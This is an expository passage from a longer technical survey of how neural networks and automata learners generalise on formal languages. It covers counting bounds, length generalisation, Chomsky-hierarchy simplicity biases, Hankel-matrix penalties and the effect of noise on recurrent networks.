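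### Counting the rules that could fit by luck

An automaton with n states over k symbols has n possible next states for each pair of a state and a symbol, and each state either accepts or rejects. With the start state fixed, there are

|H| = nᵏⁿ · 2ⁿ

such automata. Suppose one of them mislabels more than a fraction ε of all strings. The probability that it labels m random training strings correctly is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The probability that any such automaton passes is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ gives the counting bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every automaton that fits all m strings has an error of at most

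(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

For two symbols, 1,000 training strings and δ = 0.05, the bound is:

| States | Number of automata | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 0.7% |
| 10 | About 10²³ | 5.6% |
| 50 | About 10¹⁸⁵ | 43% |
| 100 | About 10⁴³⁰ | 99% |

If the right size isn't known in advance, a learner can try sizes in increasing order. If it allows a failure probability of δ/2ⁿ for size n, the first two bounds rise only to 0.9% and 6.3%.

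The bound depends on how many rules the learner considers, not on which rules they are. Any list of 64 languages chosen before seeing the data has the same guarantee as the 64 two-state automata. The guarantee is useful only if some rule on the list fits the data, so the argument for small automata also assumes that the true rule is often a small automaton.

Neural networks have far too many possible settings for this bound to explain their success. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives a bound of the same form for transformers, in which ln |H| is roughly the number of weights times the logarithm of the number of values each can take. The same count applies to recurrent networks. Butoi and colleagues trained networks with about 64,000 parameters on 10,000 strings. At 32 bits per parameter, the bound on the error is about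 14,200%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. If such networks generalise, it must be because training favours some settings over others.

Henry and colleagues also analyse a learner that draws random weights until some fit the data, which favours functions that many settings of the weights produce. Its generalisation bound depends more on the size of the smallest transformer that computes the target than on the size of the network. In their experiments with ordinary training, targets that require a larger transformer needed more data, while the size of the trained network made little difference.

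### Why the bound covers only familiar inputs

In the counting bound, "error" means the fraction of strings drawn from the training distribution that a rule gets wrong. Training data can eliminate a wrong rule only if it includes a string on which that rule fails. The counter that stops at 40 makes no mistakes on strings of up to 40 symbols, so no number of those strings can eliminate it.

A mild change of distribution can raise the error only by a limited amount. If no string is more than ten times as likely in use as in training, the error is at most ten times as large, so 0.7% could become at most 7%. But strings longer than every possible training string had zero probability in training, so no such factor limits the error on them.

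### From short strings to every length

Length generalisation needs a different argument. If two automata have at most n states each and recognise different languages, they disagree on some string of at most 2n − 2 symbols. This is the earlier theorem about automata with p and q states, with p = q = n.

The proof groups the states of both automata, at most 2n in total, so that two states share a group if they accept the same continuations of up to i symbols. When i is 0, there are at most two groups, accepting and rejecting. Raising i by one either splits a group or changes nothing, and once a step changes nothing, no later step changes anything. Since 2n states form at most 2n groups, the splitting stops by i = 2n − 2. If the two start states still share a group at that point, the two automata accept the same strings.

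For parity, n is 2, so strings of up to two symbols should be enough. Strings of up to one symbol are not. The empty string and 0 have an even number of 1s and 1 does not, and four two-state automata agree with all three labels:

| Language of the automaton | On 10 | On 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Even number of 1s | Rejects | Accepts |
| No 1s at all | Rejects | Rejects |
| Does not end in 1 | Accepts | Rejects |
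| Ends in an even run of 1s, or in none | Accepts | Accepts |

For a learner restricted to two states, the labels of 10 and 11 rule out every remaining language except parity, so the learner classifies strings of any length correctly.

The restriction to few states is essential. The counter that stops at 40 has 41 states, so by the theorem it must disagree with the two-state parity automaton on some string of at most 41 + 2 − 2 = 41 symbols. The shortest string on which they disagree is 1 repeated 41 times.

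Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, study a learner that always picks the simplest rule that fits the data. If the true automaton has n states, the learner needs only the labels of all strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols to learn it. It doesn't have to be given n, because the true automaton always fits, so the learner never picks a larger one.

They also prove that no learner can guarantee success with shorter training strings than this one needs. If two rules within the allowed complexity agree on all the training strings, any learner has to guess between them. But this result holds for every measure of complexity, however arbitrary, so it gives no reason to choose the number of states as the measure.

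### How many strings, and how long?

The theorem assumes that the learner sees every string up to the required length. For ten states, that length is 18 symbols, which gives 524,287 binary strings. A random sample can also be enough, because the counting bound can rule out mistakes on these strings and the length argument then covers longer ones. For two states, the required length is two symbols. If all seven strings up to that length are equally likely, an automaton that gets even one wrong has an error of at least 1/7. With δ = 0.05, the counting bound falls below 1/7 after 51 random strings. For ten states, the same calculation gives about 29 million strings. These are worst cases, and many languages need far fewer.

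Henry and colleagues prove a joint bound on length and sample size for transformers with fixed precision. Such a transformer behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. This excludes parity but makes the analysis easier, because the automaton can change state only a limited number of times. Let C be their upper limit on these changes in an automaton that compares the trained network with the target, and let s be the number of symbols in the alphabet. Then:

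- With training strings shorter than C, the bound gives no guarantee, whatever the number of strings.
- At length C, the guarantee needs a number of strings of the order of sᶜ.
- At length s · C, it needs fewer by a factor of at least sᶜ/2.

One of their tasks, detecting whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have occurred, shows why string length matters. Only about three in a million random strings of 15 letters contain them all, but about 92% of random strings of 75 letters do. In their experiments, with the total number of symbols held fixed, training on fewer but longer strings often gave better results on strings five times longer still.

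A recurrent network can return to earlier states, so this proof doesn't apply to it. The same trade-off still seems likely, because long strings can reach states that short ones rarely or never reach.

### Is the regular class special?

One result does seem to favour the lowest level of the hierarchy. Chen and colleagues prove that context-free grammars have no counterpart to the 2n − 2 bound. No computable function of the grammars' size gives a string length up to which two grammars can be compared to establish that they also agree on all longer strings. Such a function would let a computer decide whether any two context-free grammars generate the same language, but no algorithm can decide this for every pair.

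But the border between computable and uncomputable lengths lies within the context-free languages. In 1997 Géraud Sénizergues proved that an algorithm can decide whether two deterministic pushdown automata recognise the same language. By the reasoning of Chen and colleagues, a computable length therefore exists for deterministic context-free languages such as aⁿbⁿ and Dyck-2.

Simple counting rules can even be easy to settle. Chen and colleagues consider programs that accept a binary string if

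a · (number of 1s) − b · (length) − d > 0

where a, b and d are whole numbers of size at most T. Strings with a length of the order of T² are enough to identify the right program. Majority, the language of strings with more 1s than 0s, has a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0. It isn't regular, yet it is one of the simplest programs of this kind.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computable length exists in general for programs that can count the results of earlier counts, even with only two layers of counting. These programs can encode equations in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution. For transformers with fixed precision, which can't count without limit, the paper gives a length that is exponential in the size of the program, and shows that some programs need strings that long.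 *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gives a tight bound on the number of samples, which is also exponential in the size of the smallest program.

### A bound for inputs of any kind

Some guarantees hold wherever the inputs come from. Suppose a learner starts with all 64 two-state automata and predicts each string's label by majority vote. After each prediction, it sees the right label and discards every automaton that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining automata, so the learner makes at most six mistakes, no matter which strings it sees or how long they are. With ten-state automata, it makes at most 76 mistakes.

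Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a similar bound for neural networks. The post connects singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning in neural networks, with algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program. The learner starts with equal belief in every setting of the weights within some finite region, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after each label. For any reference setting w, the learner's total error over m inputs, in bits, is at most

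(error of w) + mε + log₂(V / V(w, ε))

V is the volume of the whole region, and V(w, ε) is the volume of the settings whose predictions match w's to within a tolerance ε on every possible input. If w is always right and the settings that match it take up a fraction 2⁻⁵⁰ of the region, the last term is 50 bits. Each wrong prediction adds at least one bit to the loss, so ignoring the tolerance, the learner makes at most 50 mistakes, even if the inputs change completely halfway through.

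The bound on the total number of mistakes assumes that the learner sees the right label after every prediction and keeps learning. It doesn't apply to a network that trains on short strings and then labels long ones with its weights fixed, because such a network could repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

The bound also describes Bayesian learning, whereas networks learn by gradient descent. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* includes the objection that gradient descent is "basically a completely different learning algorithm", because it only makes local changes to the weights.

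The condition that predictions match on every possible input is especially demanding for recurrent networks. If a network's states attract nearby vectors, its predictions still match after small changes to the weights, however long the string, so V(w, ε) is positive. In an LSTM that counts, almost any change to the weights makes the count drift, so the predictions stop matching on long enough strings. V(w, ε) is then zero and the bound is infinite. This is a reason to expect networks with real-valued weights to favour finite automata over counters. But it depends on how the network stores a count, and it doesn't mean that counting is a complicated rule. Restricting inputs to strings below some length makes the bound finite again.

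It is also unclear whether a large volume of weights corresponds to a short program. *From SLT to AIT* conjectures that it does for some architectures, but says this is probably false for neural networks in general. Bushnaq tried and failed to prove it for transformers that write out intermediate steps, and did not try recurrent networks. The main obstacle is that weights a short program doesn't need can still interfere with the computation unless they take suitable values.

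### A regular language can be the complicated one

The main objection to favouring low levels of the hierarchy is that a language's class does not measure its simplicity. Consider the strings aⁿbⁿ with n from 1 to some limit N. They form a finite language, which is regular. To recognise it, a finite automaton needs

- N + 1 states for the number of a's so far, from 0 to N
- N states for the number of b's still to come, from N − 1 to 0
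- one state for strings that have already gone wrong.

That makes 2N + 2 states, or 202 for N = 100. No two of them can be merged, because for any pair there is some continuation after which they must give different answers. A one-counter machine like the one traced earlier needs only three states to recognise aⁿbⁿ for every n: "reading a's", "reading b's" and "wrong".

The counting bound shows how much this difference in size matters. A one-counter machine uses its state, the input symbol and whether its counter is at 0 to choose its next state and whether to raise, lower or keep the counter. With three states and two symbols, there are 9¹² · 2⁶ such machines.

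| Language | Machine | Bits to pick it out | Largest error after 1,000 strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ for every n | One counter, three states | 44 | 3.4% |
| aⁿbⁿ for n up to 100 | Finite automaton, 202 states | About 3,300 | No guarantee |

If the training data contains only strings aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100, it fits both a machine that accepts aⁿbⁿ for every n and a finite automaton that accepts it only up to n = 100. A learner that prefers regular languages picks the finite automaton and rejects a¹⁰¹b¹⁰¹, while one that prefers short descriptions picks the machine that accepts every n.

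A preference for regular languages doesn't prevent memorising either, as Merrill's tree-shaped automaton showed. The class is infinite, so ln |H| is infinite and the counting bound gives no guarantee. Restricting the preference to strictly local languages doesn't help, because that class also includes every finite language if the rules can refer to the beginning and end of a string.

When the learner is a language model, prediction matters as well as simplicity, and the truncated language can predict the data better. Suppose every n from 1 to 100 is equally likely. The best unlimited model that continues the a's with a fixed probability needs about 0.44 more bits per string, because it gives some probability to strings that never occur. After about 7,300 strings, these extra bits outweigh a 3,250-bit advantage in description length. By then, the absence of longer strings is good evidence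 that the limit is real.

*How recursive is language?* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2010) describes the same trade-off for grammars. A recursive rule, which can apply inside its own result, may make a grammar simpler, but the grammar then predicts any finite set of sentences less exactly.

### When the higher grammar is the shorter one

Two studies weighed the simplicity of English grammars against their fit to data. In the earlier study, *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010) asked whether a child could infer that language has nested phrases without being born with that knowledge. They took what adults said to a boy called Adam and replaced each word with its part of speech, which left 2,336 sentence types.

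They scored each grammar by adding two logarithms. One is its prior probability, which is lower the more choices it takes to write the grammar down. The other is the probability that the grammar gives to the data. The sum measures how probable the grammar is after seeing the data, and a sum closer to zero is better. The table shows the best hand-written grammars of each kind:

| Sentence types in the data | List of sentences | One-state automaton | Regular | Context-free |
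|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −116 | −130 | −138 | −182 |
| 67 | −1,480 | −764 | −875 | −856 |
| 268 | −7,337 | −3,338 | −2,892 | −2,730 |
| 2,336 | −85,730 | −40,365 | −27,779 | −27,678 |

With very little data, memorising the sentences is best. As the data becomes more varied, a context-free grammar becomes the best choice, although the prior favours a regular grammar over a context-free one with the same number of rules of the same size. The context-free grammar does better because it can describe a noun phrase once and reuse those rules for a subject, an object or the phrase after a preposition. A regular grammar has to keep track of what follows the phrase, so it often needs a separate copy of the rules for each position. On the full data, the two context-free grammars had 69 and 120 rules, and the three regular ones had between 117 and 389.

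The context-free grammars also usually did better on unseen sentences. Perfors and colleagues took the grammars that suited a smaller set of sentences and tried them on the full data, where the context-free ones could generally parse more than the regular ones. The one-state automaton could parse everything, but only because it accepts any sequence of words.

The result depends on how one counts the data. When Perfors and colleagues counted every repetition of a sentence separately, a regular grammar scored much higher (−135,704 against −145,729). Repetition made the data almost ten times larger without making it more varied, so fit mattered more and simplicity less. When they then allowed speakers to repeat whole sentences from memory as well as build them from the grammar, the context-free grammar again scored higher, but only slightly (−133,659 against −133,958). They also could not be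 sure that they had found the best grammar of each kind.

### Do networks follow the simpler grammar?

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to transformers. The models learned to choose a verb form in sentences such as "my zebra by the yak swims". The verb could agree with the subject, a hierarchical rule, or with the most recent noun, a linear rule. All the training sentences fitted both rules.

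They wrote a context-free grammar for the hierarchical rule and a regular grammar for the linear rule, then compared them on a varied dataset of 120 sentence types and a small one of 12:

| Grammar | Simplicity (120 types) | Fit (120 types) | Sum (120 types) | Sum (12 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free, hierarchical rule | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Regular, linear rule | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
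| List of sentences | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| One-state automaton | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

On the varied data, the regular grammar fits slightly better, but the context-free grammar is much simpler and has the best combined score for fit and simplicity. Transformers trained on this data followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly on new sentences. On the small dataset, the one-state automaton has the best combined score, and transformers trained on it followed the hierarchical rule only about half the time.

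The two larger grammars each generate only 180 sentence types, so both languages are finite and therefore regular. The context-free grammar wins because it describes a regular language more briefly, not because of that language's level in the Chomsky hierarchy.

The comparison is suggestive but weak evidence about what networks prefer. It rests on two datasets. The context-free grammar beats the regular one on both, but the transformers preferred the hierarchical rule on only one. A search for shorter grammars also reduced the context-free grammar's lead on the varied data from 229 to 67. Ahuja and colleagues describe the result as a correlation, and they did not test recurrent networks.

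The training task also mattered. Across five grammatical tasks, only models trained to predict every word of a sequence consistently followed the hierarchical rule, while those trained only to produce the answer often did not. Even in networks that generalised hierarchically, the researchers could remove attention heads and leave a smaller network that followed the linear rule, so the full networks had not simply learned the simplest grammar and discarded the others.

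### Few states or short descriptions?

The natural reply to the objection is to favour few states or short descriptions and ignore the language's class. The counting bound supports both versions because it requires only a short list of candidates, and there are fewer than 2ᵇ⁺¹ descriptions of at most b bits.

Counting states is the more limited option because it leaves out every machine with a counter or a stack and can greatly overstate the complexity of a regular language. For example, a finite automaton needs 1,024 states to recognise the binary strings whose tenth symbol from the end is 1, because it has to remember the last ten symbols. Yet a regular expression for the language is short, and a recurrent network needs only ten on-off units. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) gives an algorithm for which the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the length of such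 a description, even when the number of states grows exponentially. The algorithm can also ask for the answers to questions it chooses, which ordinary training doesn't allow.

A drawback of description length is that it depends on the notation. The language aⁿbⁿ has a short description as a machine with a counter, but no finite automaton can recognise it. Translating a description from one general-purpose programming language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter for the first language written in the second. That constant matters little for long programs, but it can exceed the difference in description length between simple formal languages such as parity and aⁿbⁿ. A learner therefore benefits from a notation in which the rules it is likely to meet have short descriptions.

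A bias toward simpler rules fails in any notation if the true rule is more complicated than another rule that fits the data. For example, a learner that sees brackets nested up to three deep may treat unlimited nesting as simpler and extend the pattern to depth four. If the true language stops at depth three, this is a mistake that a learner that prefers finite automata might have avoided.

A bias toward simpler languages is also hard to apply in practice, because finding the smallest automaton that fits a given set of examples is NP-hard, and no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of states or the number of non-zero weights, so training methods have to use substitutes that change gradually, such as the size of the weights, sensitivity to noise or an approximation to the rank of the Hankel matrix.

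## Can penalties and noise push a network toward a smaller automaton?

Noise and a penalty on the weights can together make a small network behave like a finite automaton, and networks trained this way have stayed accurate on strings of a million symbols. The automaton is not always the smallest one for the task. A penalty on the Hankel matrix, the only one of these methods stated in terms of the Chomsky hierarchy, has so far improved recurrent networks only marginally.

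### A penalty on the Hankel matrix

Hou and Rabusseau (2022), in *Spectral Regularization*, propose to steer networks towards functions that are low in the hierarchy by minimising

loss + λ × (trace norm of H)

H is the Hankel matrix of the function f that the network computes, the table of prefixes u and suffixes v described earlier, with entries H(u,v) = f(uv). Let f be 1 for strings in the language and 0 for all others. For parity, part of the matrix is:

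| Prefix | no suffix | 0 | 1 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

However far the table extends, it has only two different rows. Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. For aⁿbⁿ, part of the matrix is:

| Prefix | b | bb | bbb |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| aaa | 0 | 0 | 1 |

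This diagonal of 1s continues for ever, and each new row is independent of the earlier ones, so the rank is infinite.

The rank equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton that computes f. Hou and Rabusseau credit this theorem to Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974). A finite part of the table can even be enough to build the automaton, as Balle, Quattoni and Carreras (2012), in *Local Loss Optimization in Operator Models*, explain. For parity, take only the empty string and 1 as prefixes and suffixes. This part of H is the identity matrix. Then make a second table in which the symbol 1 stands between each prefix and suffix:

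| Prefix | no suffix | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Because H is the identity here, this second table is already the automaton's transition matrix for the symbol 1. It swaps "even" and "odd". The table for the symbol 0 is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged.

The rank, like the number of states, changes in jumps, so Hou and Rabusseau replace it with the trace norm, which changes gradually. A matrix's singular values measure the strength of the independent patterns in it. The rank counts the singular values above zero, and the trace norm adds them up. A matrix with singular values 1 and 0.01 has rank 2 and trace norm 1.01. Training can lower the trace norm by shrinking the 0.01, but the rank stays at 2 until that value reaches zero. Among matrices whose singular values are at most 1, the trace norm is the largest convex function that never exceeds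 the rank.

Balle and colleagues had already used a trace norm to learn weighted automata, where it keeps the optimisation problem convex, so that every local minimum is a global one. That advantage disappears when the matrix depends on the weights of a recurrent network. Hou and Rabusseau still prefer the trace norm to a strict limit on the rank, because a strict limit would force the network to compute a regular function, and they want only to favour functions that are close to regular.

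### Estimating an infinite matrix

Hou and Rabusseau divide the Hankel matrix into layers, one for each combined length of u and v. At each training step, they include layers in order of length, stopping with probability 0.2 after each one. They then divide each included layer by the probability of reaching it. For example, the probability of reaching strings of length 10 is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so they multiply the entries for those strings by about 9.3.

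This "Russian roulette" estimate equals the true matrix on average. Its trace norm is on average at least as large as the true matrix's, so training minimises an upper bound on the intended penalty. The estimate can also take a lot of computation. With each extra symbol, the number of binary strings doubles while the probability of including them falls by only a fifth, so the expected number of strings to score is infinite.

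The test used four of the seven Tomita grammars:

| Grammar | Strings in the language |
|---|---|
| Tomita 3 | No odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s |
| Tomita 4 | No 000 |
| Tomita 5 | An even number of 01s and 10s |
| Tomita 6 | Number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 |

Hou and Rabusseau trained recurrent language models with 50 hidden units on strings of up to 12 symbols and tested them on new strings of exactly 12 symbols. With small training sets, the penalty "marginally" improved predictions on grammars 4, 5 and 6. The random estimate did modestly better than a fixed block of strings of up to 10 symbols on grammar 5, but neither was clearly better on the other grammars. Hou and Rabusseau suggest that the random estimate varies too much from step to step.

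The experiment therefore offers little support for the proposal. It also doesn't test length generalisation, because no test string was longer than the training strings.

### Does low rank mean low in the hierarchy?

For functions that output only 0 or 1, finite rank does mean that the language is regular. If the rank is r, then r of the columns determine all the others, so two rows that agree in those columns agree everywhere. Each entry is 0 or 1, so there are at most 2ʳ different rows. Prefixes with the same row can share a state, which gives a finite automaton with at most 2ʳ states.

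The rank can be much smaller than the number of states. A finite automaton needs 1,024 states to recognise the binary strings whose tenth symbol from the end is 1, but the Hankel matrix of this language has rank 11. Every column of the matrix is a weighted sum of eleven patterns, one for each of the prefix's last ten symbols and a constant one. For this language, the rank is a better measure of simplicity than the number of states.

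However, the rank doesn't follow the finer ranking of regular languages. Parity has rank 2 and the star-free language "contains aa" has rank 3, even though modular counting is usually harder for networks than star-free languages.

For functions with other values, finite rank no longer implies a regular language. Let f be the number of a's minus the number of b's. Then f(uv) = f(u) + f(v), so every row of the Hankel matrix is the row of the empty prefix plus a constant:

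| Prefix | no suffix | a | b | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| aa | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The rank is 2, the same as for parity. But the strings with f = 0 are those with equally many a's and b's, and this language isn't regular. Hou and Rabusseau acknowledge that the strings that a finite-rank function maps to non-zero values need not form a regular language.

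Low rank doesn't even guarantee a context-free language. Take the function

(number of a's − number of b's)² + (number of b's − number of c's)²

The function's Hankel matrix has rank 4, but the function is 0 exactly when a string has equally many a's, b's and c's, and the language of such strings isn't context-free. Low rank means that linear updates of a few numbers can compute the function. Those numbers can serve as counters if they can grow without limit.

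Replacing the rank with the trace norm creates a further problem, because the penalty can be lower for a non-regular language than for a language with one two-symbol string. Hou and Rabusseau's networks assign probabilities to strings, so consider two distributions over strings. The first always produces ab. Its Hankel matrix has three nonzero entries, all equal to 1, for the three ways of splitting ab into a prefix and a suffix. No two of them share a row or column, so the rank and trace norm are both 3. The second distribution produces aⁿbⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ. Its Hankel matrix has infinite rank, but a trace norm of only about 2.7.

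This happens because the trace norm also depends on how long the strings are and how widely the distribution spreads its probability across them. A distribution that always produces the same string of length L has trace norm L + 1, however simple the string's pattern. The trace norm of any distribution over strings is at most the average string length plus one.

When the target isn't regular, the penalty can still do harm by favouring an approximation. In the example, a model that stops at n = 10 has finite rank and loses less than 0.1% of the probability. The training data provides little signal about what happens beyond that point.

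### Hankel norms in newer networks

The infinite matrix is much easier to handle if a layer is linear and applies the same transition matrix at every step. The rank then gives the smallest number of state entries that can reproduce the layer's outputs, and standard equations from control theory give the singular values exactly. Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, penalise the sum of these values in state space layers. If they later remove the weakest parts of the state, the output error is at most

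2 × (size of the input) × (sum of the removed singular values)

On the Long Range Arena, a collection of long-sequence tasks, their layers were up to ten times more compressible than standard ones while remaining accurate. They build the transition matrix from 2 × 2 rotations, which reduces the computation for the main equations from order n³ to n² for a state with n entries. The amount of computation doesn't depend on sequence length. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) gives a direct formula for the solutions of these equations when the matrices are diagonal.

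This is good evidence that training can lower a Hankel norm in practice. But a network whose state has fewer entries doesn't necessarily correspond to an automaton with fewer states, because each entry can take many values. The method also requires every rotation to shrink the state slightly, so a layer's memory fades and can't store a bit indefinitely.

Mohri (2026), in *Rational Transductors*, uses Hankel norms in a generalisation bound instead of a penalty. A Rational Transductor is a transformer with a small weighted automaton running beside it. The automaton updates its state with

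hₜ = M(xₜ) hₜ₋₁

and passes this state to the transformer's layers. By a theorem that Mohri takes from earlier work with Borja Balle, functions with a Hankel trace norm of at most r can fit random labels on N strings only to a degree of about r/√N. A small trace norm therefore limits overfitting, at least on new strings from the same distribution.

Mohri argues that writing the transition matrices as a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank one "effectively" penalises the trace norm. This claim is too strong. With d state entries, the diagonal part alone can produce a function of rank d, so the small state limits the rank, rather than the form of the matrices, and no term in the loss lowers the trace norm.

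The bound also doesn't cover the task in the main experiments, counting 1s modulo 5. The values of this function don't shrink on long strings, so its Hankel matrix has infinitely many entries of the same size and an infinite trace norm. Hou and Rabusseau's penalty would have the same problem with a network that outputs 1 or 0 for every string.

The experiments do show that a suitable architecture helps. Mohri trained the model on strings of 40 symbols, using an eight-entry state and matrices that can only rotate it. It still had about 99% accuracy at 1,000 symbols, while an ordinary transformer fell to about 20%, the level of guessing. The transformer was a weak baseline, because it had a separate learned vector for each position and the vectors beyond position 40 were never trained. Mohri also reports a small loss of precision near 1,000 symbols from accumulated rounding errors, which rotations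 can't shrink because they preserve distances.

### What can a noisy network recognise?

Noise during training favours networks that shrink errors. Suppose a tanh unit receives an input that noise can shift by up to 0.5. If the input is 0, the output can be anywhere between −0.46 and 0.46, but if the input is 3, the output stays between 0.987 and 0.998. A network trained with noise therefore gives more reliable answers if its units stay close to −1 or 1.

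Noise also limits how many states a network can distinguish. Suppose a unit's value lies between −1 and 1, and noise then shifts it at random by up to 0.1 in either direction. After a given string, its possible values fill an interval at least 0.2 wide. If the network must never be wrong, two strings that need different answers after some continuation must have intervals that don't overlap. At most 11 such intervals fit between −1.1 and 1.1, so one unit can implement an automaton of at most 11 states. With D units the limit is 11ᴰ.

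M. Casey published a theorem of this kind in 1996, for networks that never err and noise that moves the state only a limited distance. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, found a mistake in the proof. Casey had argued that a bounded, closed region can hold only finitely many separate sets that each contain some open space. But infinitely many separate intervals fit between 0 and 1, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. The argument works only if the sets have a minimum size, like the width of 0.2 above.

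Maass and Orponen proved a more general result that allows for mistakes, as long as the network's probability of being right exceeds one half by a fixed margin. Under almost any realistic noise, such a network still recognises only regular languages, even with unlimited time and real-valued weights. Conversely, for every regular language, a suitable network makes no mistakes if the noise is bounded at some level that depends on the language.

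Gaussian noise is more damaging because it occasionally moves a value a long way. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, prove that a network with such noise can recognise a language only if the language consists of

- a finite list of strings, and
- all strings that end in one of a finite list of endings.

"Ends with 0" is possible, but "begins with 0" is not, and neither is parity.

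The proof limits how long earlier symbols can influence the network. At every step, the noise has some probability c of moving the state to a random place that doesn't depend on its history, so the influence of earlier symbols is multiplied by at most 1 − c. If the network must be right with probability at least 0.9, two histories that require different answers must lead to acceptance probabilities at least 0.8 apart. This becomes impossible after r more symbols if (1 − c)ʳ is below 0.8. When c is 0.01, only the last 23 symbols can matter, but when c is one in a million, the limit is about 223,000 symbols, which few strings in practice would reach.

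These theorems assume that the noise stays on when the network is in use and that hidden values stay within a fixed range. An LSTM's memory cell can grow beyond any such range, but noise still damages its counts. If each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the total error after 100 steps has a standard deviation of 0.5. The count is then off by more than half a unit about a third of the time. Noise makes unlimited counting much harder, whether or not the target language requires it.

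### Training with noise and a weight penalty

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained Elman networks of 20 tanh units on parity, the seven Tomita grammars and the language of strings that start with b and end with a. To test the effect of noise, they added it to the units' inputs. They also used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights and is a smoother alternative to the penalty on non-zero weights that Torres and Futrell used.

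The noise and the penalty can work against each other. The penalty pushes unneeded units towards 0, where tanh is steepest and noise has the most effect, while the noise pushes units away from 0. Oliva and Lago-Fernández therefore multiplied the noise on each unit by that unit's previous value, so a unit whose previous value was 0 receives no noise.

Networks reached 100% accuracy on the training and validation data for all nine languages. On Tomita 3, only four of the 20 units were active, and each was always close to −1 or 1. Four such units have 16 possible settings, of which the network used eight. From any given setting, each symbol always led to the same next setting, so the researchers could read off an automaton without choosing how finely to divide the hidden space. A standard minimisation algorithm reduced its eight states to five, the fewest possible for the language. The same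 procedure worked for every language they tried.

To test stability, they ran 20 networks per task on strings of a million symbols, though the training strings had at most 100. They show results for two languages:

| Language | Elman network with noise and penalty | Standard LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita 3 | 100% throughout | Errors from about 300,000 symbols |
| Starts with b, ends with a | 100% throughout | Errors much earlier |

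They also pushed the hidden state away from its usual values and found that it returned within a few symbols. This return prevents small errors from adding up.

The noise in this experiment was Gaussian, and no network with Gaussian noise can recognise "starts with b" at every length. The results are compatible with the theorem, because a network with large weights may forget the first symbol so slowly that the loss doesn't show within a million symbols. Switching the noise off after training would remove the limit.

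The results are strong evidence that networks trained this way are stable, but weaker evidence that noise is the cause. The LSTM differed from the other networks in architecture as well as training. A network can also merge its states without noise or a penalty, as van Rossem and Saxe's parity network did. And noise did not produce the smallest automaton directly, since three of the eight states for Tomita 3 were redundant.

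### Noise in the starting state of a language model

In large recurrent language models, noise has been less successful. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, suggest that these models fail on long texts because their states drift into regions that training never covered. For example, in a small Mamba-2 model trained at length 2,048, the standard deviation of the states was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048.

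They therefore continued training with different starting states in place of the usual zeros. After only 100 extra steps, about 0.02% of the original training, they compared how well the models predicted text beyond the training length:

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Slightly better | No improvement | No improvement |
| Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of real final states | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
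| Final state of another text | Works | Works | Works |

A network trained on texts of 2,048 symbols could handle texts of 128,000 after 500 extra training steps in which it started from the final states of other texts. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suggest that independent noise fails in the largest model because the entries of a real state depend on one another.

Here the noise is meant to cover more of the states the model will meet, whereas noise at every step pushes states apart. Training on a wider range of states doesn't turn a model into a small automaton, but it also doesn't penalise tasks that need more memory.

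### Pulling the hidden state towards learned centres

A more direct way to obtain few states is to build them into the update. Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the network k learned vectors, s₁ to sₖ, which serve as centres. At each step the network first computes an ordinary new state u. It then gives each centre the weight

αᵢ = exp(u · sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(u · sⱼ / τ)

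and replaces u with the weighted average α₁s₁ + … + αₖsₖ. The temperature τ controls how close this comes to choosing a single centre. Suppose there are two centres and the products u · sᵢ are 2 and 0. At τ = 1 the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and at τ = 0.25 they are 0.9997 and 0.0003.

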